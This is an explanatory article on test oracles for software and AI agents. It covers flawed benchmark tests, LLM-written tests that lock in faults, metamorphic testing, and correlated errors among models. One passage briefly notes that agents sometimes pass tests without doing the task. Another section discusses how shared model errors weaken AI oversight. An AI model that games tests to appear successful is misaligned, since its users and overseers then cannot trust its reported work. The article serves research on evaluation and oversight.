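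Maintainers describe functional problems as well as untidy code. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), a maintainer of the database engine Apache DataFusion reports still seeing a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. A change that treats only the symptom would pass a test that checks for that symptom.

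### Right changes that fail

Tests can also require more than the task does. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution could lack. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

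One task was to make a code-diagramming tool show declared types. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the developer fixed three faults at once. The description given to the agent covers only one, but the tests check all three.

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose those 138 because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%, since nobody audited the other 362, but it is probably well below 59%.

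In a small check that was also part of METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. Most rejected changes may be wrong even if unfair tests cause a large share of the failures on the hardest tasks.

Unfair tests also make a pass harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. The change may well be right, but the pass is little evidence that the model could have worked out the solution.

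OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and later audited it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

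This audit found both tests that reject correct code and tests that accept incorrect code. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

Strengthening tests to catch incorrect code can make them reject correct code. The new tests in *SWE-ABS* were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks until the researchers revised them. When the researchers excluded those tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 (about 15%) of the solutions that had passed the earlier tests.

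### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Coding agents often write tests along with their code. An agent that believes the refund limit is 30 days will probably still believe it when it writes the tests. It may also run its function, see that a return after 20 days gives $120, and record the result:

```python
assert refund(120, 20) == 120
```

This test passes now, with the limit wrong, and will fail when somebody corrects the limit. In Mughal and Bilal's terms, the test's authority is the current implementation.

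When a developer's new test fails, the developer checks whether the code or the test is at fault. Automatic test generators generally assume that the code is right, so they rewrite or discard any test that fails, including tests that have found a bug.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect on 145 past changes to three Python projects. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. For the comparison, they kept tests that an ordinary tool would have thrown away.

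| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail (the test defends the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail | Pass (the test reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required faulty behavior were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed a fault. In one SciPy case, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. The researchers followed the tests that required faulty behavior through the projects' later changes, and 83–91% still required it at the end.

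The faults were artificial, the model was small, and the experiment simulated a developer who accepts generated tests without reading them. The rates for a stronger model or a careful developer could be much lower. But a tool that discarded every failing test would still discard a stronger model's most useful tests. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite earlier work on shorter programs, in which tests that models wrote from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

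Other tests written by agents check very little. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 test-file changes by five coding agents for assertions and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2%. This figure overstates the problem because an agent may have edited a file that already contained good assertions. Newly created files avoid this difficulty, and the share of them with a strong check, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025. The search also could not tell whether an expected value was right, so it would have counted the assertion that 20 days earns $120 as strong.

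Agents also sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, which is the subject of *Building to the Test* (2026). *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites a finding that the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the program.

A shop can reduce the risk of copied mistakes by having a model write the tests from the policy without seeing the code, so that it can't copy the code's 30-day limit. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes a small trial of this approach with five models and ten known bugs. The models' checks agreed more closely with the stated requirement than with the program.

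This works only if the requirement is precise enough to give an expected answer, as the refund policy is. For a request such as "make the search results more relevant", nobody can write down the right output in advance, though a tester may know how the outputs of several runs should compare.

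## Metamorphic testing of programs and agents

A tester who can't list the correct results of a web search in advance can still say how the results of two searches should compare. Adding a keyword to a search, for instance, should never increase the number of results. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with Google, where "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. If the longer search had returned more, the tester would have known that at least one count was wrong without knowing the true number for either search.

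Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed and named this method in *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers usually learn nothing more from a test that a program has passed, but the three researchers assumed that the program still contained an error and used each passed test to design new ones. One of their examples is a faulty program that solves systems of linear equations. It solves one system correctly, so no check of that answer, such as substituting it back into the equations, can expose the fault. Swapping two of the equations can't change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that no solution exists.

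### Source input, follow-up input and relation

Let *f* be the function that a program is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a condition that the outputs of *f* must meet across two or more related inputs. Most relations have the form

*R*ᵢₙ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒᵤₜ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Here *x*₁ is the source input, which can come from anywhere, and *x*₂ is the follow-up input, which the tester builds from *x*₁. In the standard example, *f* is the sine function:

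*x*₂ = π − *x*₁ ⇒ sin(*x*₂) = sin(*x*₁).

To test a program *P*, the tester runs it on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs meet the condition that should hold between them. Suppose *P* returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. The tester may not know whether that is right, but *P* should return the same value for sin(π − 12). A script can repeat this check for thousands of random angles without a table of sines.

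A later review, also called *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), requires the relation to be a necessary property, meaning one that follows logically from what *f* is. If both outputs of *P* are right, they are the outputs of *f* and must satisfy the relation. A violation therefore means that at least one output is wrong, though it doesn't show which. This reasoning also assumes runs are repeatable. If the program behaves randomly, or if its data changes between runs, the outputs may differ for reasons unrelated to the tester's change.

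A pass proves only that the outputs are consistent with each other. A program that returned 0 for every angle, or always got the sign wrong, would satisfy the sine relation. By Barr and colleagues' definitions, the check is complete but unsound for the claim that both outputs are right. It isn't even complete for a claim about only one output, because an error in the other can make the check fail.

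### Splitting the refund

Suppose the $120 order consisted of two items at $60 each, both returned after 20 days. The customer could return them in one request or in two. Under the shop's policy the total refund should be the same, which gives the relation

*f*(120) = *f*(60) + *f*(60).

The table shows it applied to a correct program, a faulty program that pays 40% but deducts $5 from each request, and the refund agent, which pays the full price.

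| What the program pays | One request for $120 | Two requests for $60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the price (correct) | $48 | $24 + $24 = $48 | Pass |
| 40% minus $5 per request | $43 | $19 + $19 = $38 | Violation |
| The full price | $120 | $60 + $60 = $120 | Pass |

The test catches the faulty program even though the tester never calculated that $48 was due. But the agent passes with the wrong amount, because overpaying everyone by the same proportion satisfies the relation.

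If a program satisfies *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) for all prices in whole cents, it must refund a fixed share of every price, because its refund for *n* cents is *n* times its refund for one cent. The relation rules out fees, caps and bonuses, but programs that refund 40%, 100% or 0% of the price all satisfy it.

One known answer can settle which share is right. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review describes semi-proving, which analyses a program's code to prove that a relation holds for every input instead of testing it on a sample. If the shop had such a proof for the splitting relation, and a clerk confirmed that $48 was the right refund for $120 at 20 days, every other refund at 20 days would be right too, apart from rounding. The clerk's answer would not show whether refunds on day 14 or 15 were right.

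The relation also needs justification. If the shop's policy included a $5 handling fee for each request, the program that paid $43 would be correct and the relation would be false. Mughal and Bilal therefore classify a metamorphic relation as a form an oracle can take, not as a source of authority. The splitting relation is only as reliable as the policy, or memory of the policy, that the tester derived it from.

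Even a correct program can violate the relation by a cent because of rounding. Suppose two $10.01 items are each refunded at 40%. Returned separately, each earns $4.004, which rounds to $4.00, for a total of $8.00. Returned together, they earn 40% of $20.02, which rounds to $8.01. The tester therefore has to allow a small difference. Allowing one cent is harmless here, but allowing $5 would let the faulty program pass.

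### Compilers and databases

Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers published between 1998 and 2015 and counted about 295 real faults that metamorphic testing had found in 36 programs. The most productive application was to compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run. Testers can easily write two source programs that must behave alike, even though specifying the correct translated code is very hard.

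The simplest and most successful relation came from Le and colleagues. They ran a program on a particular input and deleted some of the statements that never ran. On that input, the shortened program must give the same result as the original, so if the compiled versions give different results, the compiler has a bug. This method exposed 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. An earlier team had replaced expressions with equivalent ones, such as *e* × 2 with *e* + *e*, and found two bugs. The two projects may also have differed in effort, but the 2018 review attributes the gap to the choice of relation.

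Databases offer similar relations because a user can request the same records in more than one way. NASA engineers tested a large store of spacecraft data by phrasing each query in several equivalent forms and comparing the results, and found several problems. Another relation splits a query into three parts, which return the records that meet a condition, those that fail it, and those that lack the value needed to decide. Together, the three results must equal the full set. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, credit Rigger and Su with using this partition to find bugs in database engines.

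Metamorphic testing can also find faults in programs that testers have examined for years. It found previously unknown faults in three of the seven small programs in the Siemens suite, which researchers had used for two decades to compare testing methods.

In all these cases the relation is exact and the program always gives the same output for the same input. The bug totals are still a poor guide to how often the method works, because they don't include the bugs it missed.

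### How many relations a tester needs

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, estimated what the method misses. They took five Java programs for tasks such as multiplying matrices and planted thousands of small faults, one per copy. They then counted how many faulty copies three methods detected. The weakest method noticed only crashes. The strongest compared each output with that of the correct program, so it had a true oracle. Metamorphic testing came between them, and its score was

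(*n*ₘ − *n*ₖ) / (*n*ₒ − *n*ₖ),

where *n*ₘ, *n*ₖ and *n*ₒ are the numbers of faulty copies detected by the relations, by crashes alone and by the oracle. A score of 0 means that the relations added nothing to watching for crashes, and 1 means that they did as well as the oracle.

Computer science students wrote the relations after three hours of training, with 90 minutes for each program, and together produced 99 valid ones. Individually, 19 relations scored at least 0.9, but 14 scored below 0.1. Reaching 0.9 took an average of three to six randomly chosen relations, depending on the program. Using all of them gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores can exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes triggered faults that the oracle's own test inputs didn't. The relations also exposed three faults that nobody had planted.

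These results are encouraging for programs of this kind, but they probably don't carry over to an agent that has misread a policy. The planted faults were slips such as a wrong arithmetic operator, which tend to affect some inputs more than others and so break a relation. An agent that misreads 14 days as 30 applies the wrong rule consistently, so its outputs may still satisfy the relation.

The students also proposed 11 distinct false relations, about one for every nine valid ones. Their trainer, who knew the specifications well, could usually spot a false one in under a minute. An undetected false relation will raise false alarms on correct programs.

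### Choosing relations

Choosing relations that differ from each other improves the odds of finding faults. Liu and colleagues asked four people experienced with the method to group the relations by similarity. Sets drawn from different groups found more faults on average than random sets of the same size, and their results varied less. For the refund agent, splitting the order and changing the return date are two different relations, while three ways of rewording the request are nearly the same one.

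A relation is more useful if a wrong program is unlikely to satisfy it by chance, a quality that Segura and colleagues call tightness. The Google relation is loose, since any count from zero to 4.2 million would have passed for the longer search. The sine relation is tight because it permits only one value. Several studies in the survey found that a relation detects more faults when the source and follow-up inputs make the program run differently, for example by taking different branches of the code.

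Studies disagree on how to choose metamorphic relations. One recommended choosing them based on the program's algorithm, while another found that relations close to the implementation detected few faults and that those based on the meaning of the task did better. In a controlled experiment with 38 testers, metamorphic relations took more effort than assertions but found more faults.

### Relations for language models

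Metamorphic testing seems well suited to language models, because text is easy to produce but labelling the right answers is slow. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or reordered sentences. Others require it to change, for instance after the tester adds a negation.

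The next table shows relations of this kind for the refund request. It assumes that the agent consistently believes in a 30-day limit.

| Change to the request | What must hold | Does it expose the $120 refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Same refund | No |
| List the items in another order | Same refund | No |
| Give the price in cents | Same amount of money | No |
| Say that the customer did *not* return the order | No refund | No |
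| Move the return from day 20 to day 10 | Larger refund | Yes |

The last relation works because the agent pays $120 on both days. But to write the relation, a tester must know from the policy that the limit lies between day 10 and day 20.

Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a smaller open model, Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated the sentiment of a text, or named the relationship between two people or things. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 60% were real errors and the rest were false alarms.

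In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a sentence about a man performing didn't follow from a given description. Given a paraphrase, it answered that the sentence did follow. An ordinary test with a labelled answer would have checked only the first response and marked it correct.

The researchers also had labels for the source inputs, so it is possible to measure how well a pass predicts a correct first answer. If passing the relation were good evidence of correctness, the first answer would be wrong less often among the tests that passed.

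| Task | First answer wrong, all tests | First answer wrong, tests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 24% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 18% |

A pass was therefore almost no evidence that the first answer was right. The likely reason is that a model that misinterprets a text also misinterprets its paraphrase, much as the refund agent repeats its error for each half of the order. (The table omits the fourth task because its texts had several correct labels and the researchers kept only one, so some right answers counted as wrong.) The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would make fewer errors of both kinds, but consistency still wouldn't be evidence of correctness.

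Many metamorphic relations for language tasks are expectations, not logical necessities. For example, Cho and colleagues recommend a relation in which writing a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger. Most readers would agree, but a model that ignores capitals isn't wrong in the way that a program that miscalculates a sine is. Segura and colleagues describe the same distinction in work on machine-learning programs, where violating a necessary property points to a fault and violating an expected one shows only that the program doesn't do what its users want.

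A confirmed violation can also be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a developer can trace a failed test to a place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters, and a developer may only be able to adjust the prompt or filter the output.

Some tools apply metamorphic relations while a system is in use. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes CHIME, which rewords a question about a software bug report in several equivalent ways and compares ChatGPT's answers. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) extends the approach to agents and compares their reasoning as well as their solutions.

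### Checking what an agent's tools return

The best results for agents come from applying a metamorphic relation to the tools rather than the model. Dip and colleagues studied web services that ignore part of a request and still return the success code 200. They sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research databases. Eleven of the databases silently accepted at least one mistake, and one count was 691 times too large.

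Suppose a catalogue holds 100 lung samples, of which 30 are frozen. An agent asks for frozen lung samples but gets the filter's name slightly wrong, so the service ignores the filter and returns 100. The researchers' program, SilentGuard, then sends two more queries and tests the relation

*N*(lung and frozen) + *N*(lung and not frozen) = *N*(lung).

A working service gives 30 + 70 = 100. The faulty one ignores the filter each time and gives 100 + 100 = 200. SilentGuard is part of the agent's harness, so it can withhold the count before the agent sees it.

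The researchers tested this with seven open models and six types of fault that the relation can detect.

| What the harness does | Wrong answers when the service is faulty | Right answers when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent that the count failed the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

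A warning alone barely helped, because the agents usually reported the number anyway. Stronger models had the same problem. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in an average of 70.2% of faulty runs without protection and 0.5% with SilentGuard.

However, SilentGuard doesn't find the right count. With a faulty service, the open models' share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other runs ended in "cannot be determined". If the count goes into a report, giving no answer is usually better than giving a wrong one.

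The 1.7% also depends on the type of fault. After fixing their method, the researchers wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. Without the check, 132 of the counts were wrong. The check withheld 79 of these and released the other 53, all of which came from faults that satisfied the relation. For example, a service that matches only the beginnings of words might count lungfish samples as lung samples in all three queries, and the sums would still agree.

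The check also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts. Each time, it had correctly detected a fault in the service, but the fault had affected one of the extra queries instead of the agent's own. A violation shows that something in the group of runs is wrong, but doesn't identify which result.

Missing data can cause false alarms. If nobody recorded whether ten of the lung samples were frozen, the service may leave them out of both partial counts, so the sum falls short of 100. SilentGuard doesn't include a third query to count them. Its relation held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried, a small sample.

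A simpler check is sometimes enough. On nine real databases, with one filter name wrong in the documentation, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Rejecting any filter name missing from the service's published list did just as well, at 21.0%. Metamorphic relations are more useful when a filter's name is valid but its value isn't. Three databases silently dropped a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as an impossible year, and relations flagged all 15 such requests without a false alarm.

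All these relations use queries that only read data, but testing the splitting relation on a live refund agent would pay the customer three times. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu ruled out follow-up tests that change a live database, so the shop would need a test copy of its payment system. Dip and colleagues tried a cruder safeguard that sent every call twice, which repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

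### Agents that answer differently each time

An agent can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a refund agent pays the right amount in 90% of runs and its errors are independent. The splitting test needs three runs, and the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. Up to 27% of tests could end in a violation even if splitting an order has no effect on the agent's accuracy.

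Each of these violations would still show that at least one payment was wrong, because a refund has only one right amount, but it wouldn't show that the agent handles split orders badly. To find that out, a tester can use statistical metamorphic testing, which Guderlei and Mayer developed for programs with random behaviour. Segura and colleagues explain that the tester runs the source and follow-up inputs many times each and checks whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance. This takes little compute for a function that runs in a millisecond but a lot for an agent that takes 40 steps. Cho and colleagues found that randomness was not a major problem in their tests, but each test called for only one short answer.

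If the shop asks for an apology letter to a customer, a reworded request may well produce a different letter that is just as good. The tester can still require both letters to state the same refund.

### Follow-up inputs that change the meaning

A paraphrase can change the facts without anyone noticing. "I returned the order 15 days after it arrived" might become "I returned the order about two weeks after it arrived". The first version qualifies for a 40% refund and the second might qualify for a full refund, so an agent that treats them differently may be correct in both cases.

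Cho and colleagues attribute most of their false alarms to limits of this kind in testing language. They used Hermes 2 to write the harder follow-up inputs, including the paraphrases, and checked the output only informally. Comparing the answers introduced more errors. For free-text answers, a program scored the similarity of the two texts and treated a score above 0.8 as the same meaning. To reduce false alarms, the researchers set their thresholds to keep only 75% of the real violations in a trial set.

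A shop can avoid much of this by changing structured data instead of prose. A script that reorders the items in an order record, or changes the return date from day 20 to day 10, has an exactly known effect. Comparing the refund fields in the two results is also safer than comparing two paragraphs about the refund.

### Relations written by models

Thinking of relations is the one step of the method that still needs a person who understands the task, and researchers have tried for years to automate it. Segura and colleagues describe a program by Kanewala and Bieman that uses a numerical function's code to predict which of three common types of relation the function should satisfy. The predicted relations detected 655 of 988 planted faults. Another tool runs a program repeatedly and searches for equations that the program's outputs satisfy, such as cos(2*x*) = 2cos²(*x*) − 1. Chen and colleagues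 note in their 2018 review that such a tool can learn a false relation from a faulty program, just as Daikon can learn a false condition.

Language models can write relations from a specification instead. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) presents AgenticMeta, a tool that tests simulations of physical systems. One model extracts candidate relations from the requirements, and a stronger model then revises them to fit the specification more closely. According to the paper, this can make the results more repeatable, although the relations may still vary between runs.

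A model that writes metamorphic relations without access to the specification might assume the usual 30-day window and propose that a return on day 20 earns the same refund as a return on day 10. The refund agent would pass that test because it pays $120 on both days, but a correct program would fail because it pays $120 on day 10 and $48 on day 20. A person with the policy page open could reject the relation in seconds, as the trainer did with the students' mistakes.

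## Agreement between independent programs or models

A metamorphic relation compares runs of one program. The shop could instead have someone write a second refund calculator, which may also be wrong, and compare the two programs' answers. In 1981, Davis and Weyuker called such a second program a pseudo-oracle.

Comparing the two programs exposes an error if the second calculator calculates a refund of $48 and the refund agent calculates $120, but it detects no error if both calculate $120.

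### Four ways to compare answers

Differential testing, as Mughal and Bilal define it, runs two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. The programs often exist already, like two C compilers, and neither has to serve as the reference. With language models, a tester can also sample one model several times and keep the most common answer (self-consistency), or take a vote among different models.

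| Method | What the shop would compare | An error that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-oracle | The agent's refund and a purpose-built calculator's | Both misread the policy |
| Differential testing | The refunds from two existing systems | Both systems use last year's policy |
| Repeated sampling | Five answers from one model | The model consistently assumes a 30-day limit |
| Vote among models | Answers from five models | Most of the models assume a 30-day limit |

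Repeated sampling corrects occasional errors but reinforces a model's usual mistake. If a model wrongly answers $120 in 70% of runs and answers $48 in the rest, the majority answer from 15 runs will be $120 about 95% of the time.

Some systems intervene only when programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. The shop could similarly send a refund to a clerk whenever two programs disagree on it. This catches errors that only one program makes.

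### The argument from agreement

Many people want to conclude more than this, namely that an answer is right because two sources agree on it. Knight and Leveson report that supporters of dual programming proposed running two versions on huge numbers of tests and assuming that every matching output was correct. The argument needs three premises:

1. Each source is usually right.
2. Their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.
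3. When both are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer.

Let each source err with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both err is

*e* = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two wrong answers match with probability *c*, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

*ec* / (1 − 2*p* + *e* + *ec*).

The table gives the results for two checkers that each err 10% of the time.

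| Correlation of errors | Both err | Agreed answers that are wrong, if wrong answers match 10% of the time | The same, if wrong answers always match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The last column applies to any yes-or-no verdict, such as "this refund is correct", because there is only one way to be wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, a second checker's agreement lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 6%. Wrong answers are more likely to differ when the output is a refund amount, but not if the programs share a misreading. For example, every program that applies a 30-day limit will pay exactly $120.

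Majority voting relies on each checker being right more often than not. If three independent checkers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A checker with a good overall record may still be usually wrong about one kind of case, such as returns between day 15 and day 30.

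### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test the second premise. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers gave them all the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values for each input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

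The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, and Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification caused any of these faults.

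### The critics and the authors' answer

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was a leading advocate of N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program run together and vote on the output. He and three former students criticized the experiment, arguing that the program was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' methods too casual. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

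In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Their own versions had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, examined 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

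The complaint about size has some merit, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they tested. They also hadn't claimed that voting was useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. Based on the individual failure rates in the original paper, the vote would be expected to fail on about one if the versions failed independently. Voting removed most of the failures, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the rest by a factor of about 40.

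Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates safety-critical software needs.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Across a million inputs, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

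The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points, a step the program requires. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Switching to another agent or programming language didn't prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The researchers also took a majority vote in every possible group of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad version accounts for more than half of the single-version failures. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting seems to have removed the unusual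 mistakes, but when two of the three versions shared the common mistake, the group still failed on almost all the inputs it affected.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% when the programs came from a single model. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. For a refund calculator, the edge cases would include returns on days 14 and 15.

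### When different models give the same wrong answer

The third premise holds poorly for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors mislead a vote among models whatever their cause.

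*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, although giving weak models an equal vote could also lower the score. It adds that the models collectively "know" the answer, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

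Averaging numerical answers runs into the same trouble. For *n* equally accurate sources whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging three sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% for independent sources. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when something unlikely happens.

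Models can make similar errors when estimating fixed quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of 15 small models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, so using a model from a second company may not provide much independence.

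### Are stronger models more alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the two came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce.

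Two studies from 2026 provide contrary evidence. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, and that the most correlated pairs were made up of weak models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a common-sense test of 12 models, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs.

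The studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Two strong models may rarely get the same question wrong but still choose the same wrong option when they do. Errors in the answer key would exaggerate this agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

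Whether to trust an agreed answer depends on both the checkers' accuracy and the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each err 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.8, err together in 1.6% of cases. That is much better than 5.5%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from using more accurate checkers, since adding the second one lowers the rate of undetected errors only from 2% to 1.6%.

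### Shared mistakes or just hard questions?

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. When the researchers allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues found that a set of only OpenAI models showed almost no excess correlation until they added models from other companies for comparison. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the models share misconceptions or the questions are hard.

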